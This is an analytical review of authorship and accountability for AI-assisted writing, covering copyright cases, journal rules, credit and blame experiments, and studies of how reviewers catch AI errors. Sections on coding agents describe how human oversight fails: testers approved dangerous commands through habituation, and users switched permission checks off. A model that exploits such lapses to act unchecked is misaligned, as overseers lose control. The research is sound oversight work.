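Brooks (2026), in *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, summarises the two sides. Allen compares Midjourney to a camera and relies on an 1884 decision in which the Supreme Court accepted a photograph as a work of authorship. The photographer had posed his subject, chosen the costume and arranged the scene. The Copyright Office replies that Midjourney, not Allen, determined what the picture looked like. It says he could have registered only his later edits if he had disclaimed the AI-generated parts.

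Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial. The government made its request on 16 January 2026 in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The case was still pending on 25 November, according to *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026). The Office controls registration, so its view of prompts is influential, but the courts make the final decision.

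### A Chinese ruling and a British rule

The Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result in *Li v. Liu* in November 2023. Li had made a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion and sued Liu for using it. The court also began from the principle that a work needs a human author, but it held that Li was the author. It found that he had chosen more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result, so the picture reflected his own intellectual achievement and personal expression.

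The American and Chinese authorities agree about who can be an author but disagree about whether prompts count as the user's expression. The Beijing court held that a long series of prompts and adjustments did, while the US Copyright Office treats such a series as requests. The Beijing ruling does not bind other Chinese courts. Japan's official guidelines allow for a result like the Beijing court's, since they list the number of attempts and the user's selection from several outputs among the relevant factors.

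British law protects computer-generated works that have no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of such a work is taken to be "the person by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation of ...", and protection lasts for 50 years. Hong Kong and New Zealand have copied the wording. An official in Manchester who accepted the model's first draft might therefore count as its author, although the developer could argue that it made the necessary arrangements. When the UK's Intellectual Property Office reviewed the rule in 2022, it found no case that had applied it to AI.

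The rule may not last. The UK Government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* on 18 March 2026, after a public consultation. Mondaq's *UK Government Report on Copyright and AI Concludes More Evidence Is Needed* says that the consultation found the rule uncertain and little used, and that the government concluded it could be repealed. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) says the government prefers to end protection for wholly computer-generated works and keep it for works to which a person has contributed creatively. In March this was only a proposal, and the government planned to keep monitoring how people use the rule.

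### How finely can a person steer by choosing?

One can measure how much a person could steer a text by counting the texts she could have ended up with. The usual unit is the bit, one choice between two equally available options. Choosing once from k options gives log₂ k bits, and choosing n times gives n × log₂ k bits.

An official who picks one of eight drafts of a briefing makes a choice of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the briefing instead has 20 paragraphs of 100 words and the model offers four versions of each, she makes a 2-bit choice for every paragraph, or 40 bits in total. She is then choosing among 4²⁰ possible briefings, or about 1.1 trillion.

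| Method | Possible texts | Bits | Words to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of eight drafts | 8 | 3 | 16,000 |
| Pick one of four versions of each of 20 paragraphs | 1.1 trillion | 40 | 8,000 |
| Pick one of three suggestions for each of 200 phrases | about 10⁹⁵ | 317 | 6,000 |

Choosing among smaller pieces lets her steer the text in far more ways while reading less. To get 40 bits by choosing among complete drafts, she would need 1.1 trillion of them, and reading them at eight minutes each would take about 17 million years.

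These figures are upper limits. If she accepts the first version of a paragraph nine times out of ten and otherwise picks evenly among the other three, each choice conveys only about 0.63 bits, and all her choices for the briefing together convey about 12.5 bits. She also has less influence than the table shows if two of the four versions differ only slightly in wording.

Even a full 40 bits doesn't show that she was creative. She could roll a four-sided die for every paragraph and reach any of the same trillion briefings without reading a word. The count also doesn't reflect what each choice is about. Deciding whether to include the warning that boiling water doesn't remove lead counts as 1 bit, but it matters more to residents than 20 one-bit choices between "however" and "but".

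The number of choices doesn't settle who the legal author is either, because the US Copyright Office asks who determined the expression and whether any selection or arrangement was creative. The official could argue that she selected 20 elements, many more than two or three. The Office could answer that the model had already set the subject and order of every paragraph, so she had only picked a single output 20 times. Her claim would be stronger if she had also decided which topics to include and moved the paragraphs around. Even then, a plumbing company could copy one of the AI-written paragraphs into its brochure without infringing her copyright.

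### When the choices change what comes next

The official contributes 40 bits whether the model writes all 80 paragraph versions in advance or waits for each choice and writes the next four versions to follow it. But her influence on the briefing can differ. Suppose she picks a version of the third paragraph that stresses how many lead pipes are left. If the model has already written the later versions, the rest of the briefing may still be about the city's success in replacing pipes. If it writes them after she chooses, her choice can change the direction of everything that follows.

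In *What Makes Creation Human?*, a philosophical paper about authorship, Cao (2026) argues that authorship depends on whether a person's reasons shape the work as it develops. On this view, having the final say over which version to keep does not make someone an author, and neither does having the first idea or doing a lot of the work by hand.

Cao starts from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, under which a system must respond to the reasons of the people behind it. The difficulty is that a writer often doesn't know her reasons at the start and discovers them while working. Cao therefore proposes four conditions:

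- The person's reasons can form and change during the work.
- She reflects on what the system offers before making it part of her own thinking.
- Her reasons make a real difference to how the work develops afterwards.
- She can reject the direction the system takes by default and send the work elsewhere.

Cao also requires that some responsibility for the work be traceable to the person, and does not claim that meeting all these conditions is enough for authorship.

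On this account, the official who picks one of eight drafts is not the author, which is also the Copyright Office's view. But Allen might have a stronger claim to authorship under Cao's test than under the Office's, if what he saw in each picture changed what he asked for next. Cao's explanation also seems closer to why people credit artists with a work, though how the public assigns credit is a separate question.

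Found art is one difficulty for Cao's test. Marcel Duchamp submitted a factory-made urinal to an exhibition in 1917, and many people now consider him the author of that artwork, though he had no influence on how the factory developed it. A defender of Cao could reply that the artwork includes the title and the act of submitting it as art, which Duchamp did shape. But that reply would also support calling someone an author if they pick an AI-generated picture and give it a clever title, so it weakens the test. A more practical problem is that the conditions concern what a person was thinking, which a finished text doesn't record. Cao offers them mainly as questions for creators to ask themselves, and they suit that purpose better than settling disputes.

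### Why journals refuse to list AI as an author

Even if a language model writes most of a scientific paper, the main editorial bodies do not allow journals to name it as an author. According to Xexéo, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, says AI tools cannot meet the requirements for authorship because they cannot take responsibility for the work. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, takes the same view but lets authors publish AI-generated content if they fully disclose it.

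The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, drafted the paper or critically reviewed its intellectual content, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for the work. An AI model cannot meet the last condition, however much of the paper it wrote.

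A reviewer can qualify as an author more easily under these conditions than under copyright law. A researcher who designed a study, had a model draft the paper and reviewed the draft critically can be the paper's author, because critical review counts in place of drafting. But someone who reviewed the finished paper without contributing to the research cannot.

Six statisticians with editorial experience discussed these rules at a conference in August 2026, and Yan, Glickman and colleagues (2026) published an account in *Generative AI in Publishing*. The panel judged AI use by whether the named authors understood the work, had verified it, had made an identifiable intellectual contribution, and could answer for every claim, rather than by how much text a model had generated.

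The editors disagreed about how much AI help with ideas is acceptable. Lan Wang had reservations about using AI to generate research ideas or write a whole paper, while Jun Yan would allow help with ideas, code and proofs. An audience member then asked who should get the credit if a powerful system produces correct and creative research. Wang and Minge Xie conceded that AI may one day do a major share of the intellectual work, and the panel left the question open. Their rule works well for deciding who must answer for a paper, but it may credit an important discovery to an author who did little of the thinking.

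### Being able to defend each claim

Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, argues that to answer for a claim, researchers need "authorial warrant", which means that they can understand, justify and defend each claim within their part of the work. Disclosing that they used a model doesn't supply this, because they could report every prompt and still be unable to explain why a conclusion follows.

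Suppose a researcher with data on 60 patients asks a model which statistical test to use, runs the one it recommends, and reports in a paper that a drug works. Mirończuk calls this cognitive delegation, because the model's output shaped what the paper claims or how it supports the claim. If a reader asks why she chose that test, she has to explain why it suits her data, not just say that the model recommended it. Having a model correct her grammar is normally routine delegation and doesn't create the same duty.

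The same task can involve delegating either routine work or a judgement. A researcher who asks a model for 50 possibly relevant papers, judges each one herself and searches elsewhere for others has delegated routine work, but if she uses the model's list to settle which evidence counts, she has delegated a judgement.

Mirończuk's standard is more lenient than North Carolina's rule for engineers because it doesn't require the researcher to be able to produce the result from scratch. She may check sources, run tests or compare alternatives, depending on the task, but final approval alone is not enough. Mirończuk contrasts research with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's account of "distant writing", in which a person specifies a literary work, curates the model-generated text and remains accountable for the result. That role may be enough for a novel, but a scientific claim needs someone who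 can give the reasons for it.

The philosopher Neil Levy objects to the rule that excludes AI. In large collaborations, often no human author can answer for the whole paper either, as with Hardwig's 99 physicists. If that doesn't disqualify the physicists, it can't be the reason for disqualifying a model. Mirończuk responds that each physicist only has to be able to defend the claims in her own contribution, and that a model can't defend any claim.

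I find the first half of this reply convincing. The second half has the same weakness as the comparison with Brandom's parrot, because a model can often produce a good defence of a claim. The Committee on Publication Ethics excludes models because they cannot take responsibility, which is a stronger reason.

The proposal also needs a way to check whether authors have the warrant they should. Editors learn little from disclosure alone. Mirończuk cites a study by He and Bu (2026) in which about 70% of journals had a policy on AI, but only about 0.1% of the papers examined since 2023 disclosed any use. As with Ye's checkpoints, an editor could ask the authors to defend a few central choices before publication. An author could get the answers from a model beforehand, but would find it harder to fake understanding in a conversation than in writing.

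### Accountable for words that anyone may copy

Suppose the researcher checks every claim in a paper that a model drafted from her study, can defend all of them, and leaves the wording alone. The journal can properly list her as the author. She must correct any claim that is wrong, and may have to retract the paper if the error is serious. But in the US Copyright Office's view, she owns no copyright in the model's sentences, so she has few rights to transfer to a publisher. Someone who copies a page without credit may commit plagiarism, which breaks academic rules, without infringing any copyright of hers.

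The water official is in the same position. The city could not use copyright to stop the plumbing company from reprinting the paragraph with the claim that 4,200 pipes are gone. But when the figure turns out to be false, the official still has to withdraw it and should tell the company.

Legal authorship and responsibility were separate before AI. In the United States, an employer is normally the legal author of what its employees write as part of their jobs, so an official who typed every word of the briefing herself would not own it either, but she would still have to answer for it. Similarly, the Ninth Circuit judges did not need to ask who owned the copyright to suspend Mike Sethi over a brief that other people, and probably a model, had written for him.

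## How well do people catch errors in AI-generated work?

The rules for lawyers, publishers and engineers are based on the assumption that a competent reviewer can usually find the errors in AI-generated work. Researchers test this by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers miss. In the experiments below, reviewers missed more than half of the errors that gave no outward sign. People who approved an AI system's actions one at a time missed even more, but their task was too different for a fair comparison.

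### Planted defects in finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write short Python programs with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code on its own. They were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated themselves as intermediate programmers. One of the six tasks was to write a program that keeps a running total of a member's charges, treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent about it.

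The agent wrote correct code in two of each person's six tasks. In another two, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, the code passed the check but had silent defects, meaning that it broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions and did not prove the code correct.

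Participants readily spotted the defects that the check caught, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 that it missed (39%). Beginners fixed 17% of these, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Participants with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less.

The 39% may understate how many defects people noticed, because it counts only those they fixed, and some participants saw evidence of a defect but misread it. A person reviewing a briefing doesn't have to repair a doubtful sentence and can instead cut it or send it back. On the other hand, each participant had only one function to examine and a written list of requirements to check it against, which is more help than most reviewers get.

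Participants' confidence in the code was almost no guide to whether it was correct. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. But these ratings were useful only for comparing a person's own checks, since someone who generally rated herself as thorough had not necessarily checked more than someone who rated herself lower.

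Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairs. But they also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they caught the defect (62%, compared with 43%), which is consistent with stopping to read and think. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish good reviews from bad ones, and eye movements did not do so reliably. An employer would learn little about whether someone had reviewed the work from how much she typed or clicked.

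### Automation bias and fluent prose

People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, traces the idea to aviation and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured it in 27 radiologists. The radiologists assigned standard categories to 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

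| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right after a bad suggestion. Bad suggestions don't account for the whole drop, because correct suggestions presumably raised the scores in the middle column. The radiologists also had the image in front of them, while the official with the water briefing has only the sentence about 4,200 pipes until she opens the register.

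AI-written text can also lack the signs of uncertainty that help a reviewer find errors. A junior colleague who drafts the briefing without knowing how many pipes the city has replaced might write "around 4,000?", leave a gap, or write a vague sentence, and the official would see what to check. A language model can write an invented figure as smoothly as one from the register. In *Lexos*, a lawyer read both briefs in full and missed the invented citations.

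This explanation is plausible but needs testing. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the studies it found had not directly tested whether fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely. To test this, researchers would have to give reviewers the same errors in both polished and hesitant prose.

A doctor who reviews AI-written clinical notes may rarely encounter an error. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues, who examined 12,999 sentences in tests of language models that write such notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47%, or about one sentence in 68, and judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or care. They also found an omission rate of 3.45%.

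Hospitals that use AI to draft notes rely on the doctor to find errors before the note enters the patient's record. *From authoring to editing*, which proposes training for junior doctors who use these systems, points out that the doctor must be competent to review the note and must actually review it. It argues that the published evidence shows neither, because researchers have mostly measured how much the software saves time and reduces doctors' workload.

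### Approving commands one at a time

A person who approves each step of an AI's work has a chance to stop mistakes before they do damage. Coding agents are a good test of this kind of supervision because many ask permission before they run a command, which can be as harmless as listing the files in a folder or as serious as deleting them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more other requests. This decline is consistent with habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that recurs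 without consequence.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review these requests badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own projects at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which would tend to make people more careful, and even more of them would probably have missed a less obvious danger.

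In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. How people avoid the requests is better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a common type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

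Software practitioners describe the same problem in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They gave up reviewing the information their agents showed them because they were short of time, tired or had too much to read. The paper warns companies not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, since users may approve out of habit or to keep moving. It also notes that a refusal can be ambiguous. A user who won't let an agent open her password file may be refusing access to only that file, or she may not want the agent to attempt anything that needs her password. The paper recommends that tools let users specify which they mean.

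Even an attentive person can't always tell what a request will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever instructions the file setup.py contains, which the request doesn't show.

The same paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent's request for approval was uninformative; a few involved both. People choose which problems to report, so these numbers don't measure how often approval fails. The reports suggest that it would help if agents asked less often and explained more, since users accepted the risk of switching off approval to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

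### Interrupting instead of approving

A person can also let an agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users move towards this as they gain experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Over the same kind of span, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds long.)

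Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to watching for problems. That is reasonable, but people who complete 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start, and they may attempt harder work that needs more correction. Also, not every interruption is a caught error. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, it found that people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The data cannot show how many mistakes people missed.

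*SWE-chat* (2026), which collected coding sessions from real users, found that they interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they were working. They pushed back against its response after about 46% of prompts. Users objected roughly ten times as often after seeing a response as while the agent was producing it. Much apparent live supervision of an agent consists of reviewing finished work in small portions.

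Watching closely can help when the danger is visible. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to manipulate people, for example with hidden terms or a preselected costly option. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants fell for these tricks less often when they were supervising an AI agent. They avoided them mainly by being cautious, and often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected.

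Supervising also had drawbacks. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. They recognised fewer of the manipulative designs as manipulative, worked harder and felt less in control. Stopping the task is a good defence against a suspicious purchase, but it would do less for the water official, who still has to publish a briefing.

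### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Even a person who reads every suggested phrase may not judge it independently. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes experiments in which people wrote more positive or more negative reviews depending on which way the software's suggestions leaned. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that suggestions, especially paragraph-long ones, could also influence writers' opinions.

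*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, a 2024 follow-up that Jakesch co-wrote, states its main claim in its title (cited in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 2024). *Reactive Writers* (2026) likewise concludes from the earlier research that biased models can shift both what people write and the attitudes they hold afterwards.

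*Reactive Writers* examined how this might happen when suggestions appear at the cursor as a writer types. She evaluates the idea on the screen and elaborates on it instead of searching her memory for something to say. The paper calls this reactive writing. A writer can therefore reject many suggestions and still spend the whole session on subjects that came from the model.

The water official could come to stress the replaced pipes in this way without deciding to. If the software keeps offering ways to finish sentences about them, she may edit every phrase carefully and still end up believing they are the main news.

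These results don't show that she would be safer with a finished draft. If longer suggestions have more influence, a complete briefing might sway her more than separate phrases do. With either method, she could guard against this influence by writing down her main points before she sees any of the model's text, then comparing them with the result.

### Checking along the way or at the end

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, came close to comparing the two forms of oversight directly. They had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the agent stopping for confirmation at intervals and once with it stopping only at the end. The researchers planted one error in each of these trials, usually copied from a real agent's failure, and added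 one trial without an error so that people would not always expect one.

When a participant marked a step as wrong, the agent repeated that step and everything after it. The image task had 12 steps of ten seconds each. If the agent made a mistake at step 2, it would need 30 seconds to redo three steps if the participant checked after step 4, but 110 seconds to redo 11 steps if the participant waited until the end to check.

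The researchers chose when the agent should stop by calculating which schedule had the shortest expected total time. The calculation used how long a person takes to confirm the work and to find a faulty step, how long the agent takes to redo a step, and how likely each step is to be correct. Stopping more often adds confirmation time but reduces the time spent finding faulty steps and redoing work.

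| | Check at the end | Checks along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 265 seconds | 229 seconds |
| Change in time when the error came early | – | about 29% less |
| When it came in the middle | – | about 2% less |
| When it came late | – | 4.5% more |

The intermediate checks cut total time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had only the latest steps to consider. These results agree with Luo and Ding's advice to review early, which they had tested only with language models as reviewers.

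The saving depends on how often the agent fails. Zhou and colleagues assumed that each image-editing step had a 91% chance of being correct, so the agent would complete all 12 steps without a mistake about 32% of the time (0.91¹²). At 99% per step, that rises to about 89%, and reviewers would find no errors in most intermediate checks. Habituation could then become a problem, as it did with permission requests.

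Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, not how many errors got past each kind of check, so their experiment supports checking early to avoid wasted work but doesn't show which method catches more mistakes. Most participants believed that the intermediate checks reduced errors, but the programmers who missed silent defects were confident too, which is a reason not to rely on that belief.

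### Five errors and a 90% reviewer

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors can still easily miss one in a document that contains several. Suppose a draft contains five errors and she has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. She has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of catching all five, and a 41% chance of missing at least one. To have a 90% chance of catching all five, she would need about a 98% chance of catching each one.

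The measured rates are much lower than 90%. The table applies the same calculation to them.

| What people had to catch | Share they caught | Chance of catching five out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Silent defects in code | 39% | 1% |
| Wrong mammogram suggestions, very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 2% |
| Wrong mammogram suggestions, inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | 0.03% |
| A dangerous command among routine requests | 13.6% | 0.005% |

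The last column is only an illustration, because real errors differ in difficulty and people do not catch them independently. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in a task called Conflicts. For the same average catch rate, differences like these lower the chance of catching everything. If a reviewer has a 99% chance of catching each of four errors and a 54% chance of catching a fifth, her average is still 90%, but her chance of catching all five is 52%, compared with 59% if she had a 90% chance of catching each one.

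A separate problem is that the chances of catching each error may not be independent. Suppose all five errors in the water briefing are invented figures that can be checked against the department's register. The official finds all five if she opens the register and none if she doesn't. If she opens it nine times out of ten, each error still has a 90% chance of being found, as before, but her chance of catching all five is now 90%. Her chance of missing all five is 10%, compared with one in 100,000 if the chances were independent.

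At the opposite extreme, she never misses more than one error in the same draft, and her chance of catching all five is 50%. If we don't know how her misses are related, we can say only that a reviewer who catches 90% of errors will catch all five between 50% and 90% of the time. In every case she misses half an error per draft on average, but the misses may be spread over many drafts or concentrated in a few very bad ones.

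The evidence is mixed on whether missed errors cluster by person. Figures from Dissanayake and colleagues imply that six people fixed both of their silent defects and 13 fixed neither. If each person's two results were unrelated, the expected numbers would be about five and 12, so there is little sign that the same people kept missing defects. But each person's two defects were in separate programs. Several errors in one document are more likely to be missed for the same reason, such as nobody opening a source or the reviewer being in a hurry.

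Noticing one error may also make a reviewer more alert to others. A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews said that discovering an AI system had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, people caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. These numbers are small, and people did no better overall on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one. If the effect is real, a draft whose only faults are hidden contains nothing to make its reviewer more alert.

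### Which aids improve detection?

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to help people check the work of an agent that uses the web. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm had only the usual record of the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, and ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant ordering pizza read in the record that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

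The researchers then gave another 12 people three kinds of summary and asked them to judge whether the agent's answer to a question was right. People found the most errors with a specification of the task, fewer with citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they often said that the agent's approach was reasonable, even though an agent can carry out a reasonable approach incorrectly. Seeing the overall process made people more prone to this mistake.

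For the final test, also with 12 people, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how much results normally vary). Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement. When people missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than with the old display. A study this small could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a concern for anyone who vouches for the work.

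**Checking the plan first.** Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its permission requests. They seem to pay more attention to plans, perhaps because there are fewer of them and because a plan shows what the agent is trying to do. But users may reject a plan that has no mistakes because they want something different. In research by He and colleagues, cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, involving users in planning did not lead them to trust an agent appropriately. An outline of the water briefing might show the official that the warning about boiling is missing, but she couldn't check the pipe count because the outline wouldn't include it.

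**Showing people what they missed.** After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their programs had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. This is the largest improvement in any of these experiments, but everyone received the results, so practice may account for some or all of it. Average confidence hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Participants may have learned to check more without learning how often they were wrong.

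A department could do something similar by planting a few false figures in drafts, telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, and removing the figures before publication. It could then also measure how often its staff catch such errors in the kind of documents it produces.

**A second reader.** Two people who each independently catch 90% of errors would together catch 99%, raising the chance of catching all five from 59% to 95%. Two people who each catch 39% would together catch 63% and have only a 10% chance of catching all five. For a defect as hard to catch as the one in the Conflicts task, a second reader would raise the chance of finding it from 8% to 15%.

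Those figures are optimistic because two readers often miss the same things. Both may trust the same outdated register, or the second may assume that the first has already opened it. Five people signed the briefs in *Lexos*, which still contained errors. A second reader would help the department more if she had a different job from the first. One reader could check every number against the register. The other, without seeing the first reader's notes, could read the briefing as a parent with lead pipes would and list what is missing.

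## Whom do people credit and blame when AI wrote and a person approved?

Other people decide how much to blame a reviewer when she misses an error and how much credit she deserves when the work turns out well. Researchers mostly measure these judgements with vignettes, short invented stories about a person whom participants then rate. The ratings show people's opinions about who is responsible, which can be wrong.

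### Putting one's own name on the model's text

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, studied how people judge themselves. They asked 30 people to produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and publish them on a website. The language model GPT-3 wrote three of the four, and each method gave the person less influence than the one before:

- *Writing*: the person typed 100 to 200 words unaided.
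- *Editing*: the person received the model's text and could change up to 30 words.
- *Choosing*: the person picked one of three texts.
- *Getting*: the person received one text and could not change it.

Participants then rated who each text should belong to, on a 100-point scale from "me" to "AI". They felt that all three AI-written postcards belonged to them far less than the one they had typed. Whether they had edited, chosen or simply received a text made no detectable difference. They also rated who controlled the content on a similar scale. They felt more in control when they edited an AI text than when they chose or received one, but picking one of three texts felt no different from getting only one. An official who picks one of eight drafts may not feel much in control either.

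People who felt more in control of a text also felt slightly more ownership of it. A 10-point rise in felt control went with a rise of about 2 points in ownership. But the editors could change only 30 words, so the experiment doesn't show how someone would feel after rewriting half a draft.

The website had an empty box for the author's name, and for each of the three AI methods, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI in it. Most entered their own names, even on postcards they thought should belong to the AI. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. One participant thought there was no need to mention the AI if the sender had reviewed the text. Another expected friends to be offended that the sender couldn't be bothered to write.

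In a second study, 96 other people each received two postcards and believed that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other. GPT-3 had written both. This time people picked the author from a menu, and 71 (74%) named the AI, compared with 7 of the 30 (23%) who had received a finished text in the first study. The two studies differed in other ways, but offering "AI" as an option probably accounts for much of the increase. An employer who wants staff to disclose their use of AI could start by asking about it on a form.

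Seventy-nine people credited Sasha, the human ghostwriter, and 71 credited the AI. Draxler and colleagues describe this gap as large and statistically significant, but the McNemar's test result they report, 31.92, is inconsistent with these counts. The test compares the people who credited only Sasha with the people who credited only the AI. It squares the difference between the two groups and divides by their total. The difference is eight, so the total is at least eight and the result cannot exceed 64/8, or 8.

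### Less credit for good work, as much blame for bad

In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023) predicted how outsiders would judge someone who used AI: it "elevates the bar for earning credit, but standards for assigning blame remain the same". They argued that people earn credit through effort, skill and creativity, and a person who has a model write a text usually contributes less of each. Blame doesn't depend on those contributions, so a person who carelessly publishes something harmful can deserve full blame however little work she put into it.

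Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested part of this prediction on 1,802 people: 463 in the United States, 448 in Britain, 603 in China and 288 in Singapore. Each person read one story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin had produced the post in one of three ways:

- with a standard language model such as ChatGPT
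- with a personalized model, trained further on Robin's earlier writing
- by hand, using information from the internet

The post contained either useful information that helped many people or disinformation that harmed many people. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points the average rating changed when Robin used AI instead of writing by hand.

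| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalized model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

The loss of credit for using a standard model was statistically significant in all three countries and fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations in Britain, 0.96 in the United States and 0.59 in China. The losses with a personalized model could be due to chance. So could all the changes in blame except the two British increases. (A programming error spoiled the Singapore results for writing by hand, but people there gave Robin 17.6 points less credit for using the standard model than the personalized one.)

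Robin therefore received less credit when using AI, with no reliable reduction in blame. In Britain, blame rose, which was a worse outcome for Robin than Porsdam Mann and colleagues had predicted. Even when writing by hand, Robin received more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one, so AI did not create the whole imbalance. However, Earp and colleagues caution against comparing the credit and blame scales directly.

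Some participants' explanations resemble the commitment account of responsibility. "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility," wrote a 36-year-old American man. Others thought Robin should have checked the post properly. But Robin only skimmed the post in every version of the scenario, so the experiment cannot show whether people would blame a careful reviewer as much.

### Help from a machine and help from a person

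Robin might lose credit because the help came from an AI, or because Robin had help at all. Formosa and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations by asking 602 people about a writer who had a low, medium or high amount of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. The amount of help affected how far participants saw the writer as the novel's author and creator, and how responsible they considered the writer to be. Whether the help came from a person or an AI made no difference to these judgments.

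This suggests that Robin would also have lost credit for publishing a post that a friend wrote. The second postcard study is consistent with this, since people felt slightly less ownership of the texts when they thought Sasha, rather than an AI, had written them (a difference of 0.21 standard deviations).

The novelist's responsibility changed with the amount of help, but Robin was blamed no less when a model did nearly all the writing. These results are compatible because being responsible for a novel mostly means having made it, while Robin was blamed for publishing something harmful without checking it.

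The results for personalized models also suggest that people judge the person's contribution. Participants told Earp and colleagues that the output drew on Robin's earlier work and ideas. Writers may not feel the same about their own texts. In the first postcard study, half the participants used a model trained on their writing and half only believed they did. Draxler and colleagues found no difference in how much the two groups felt the texts were theirs, but with 15 people in each group, they could easily have missed one.

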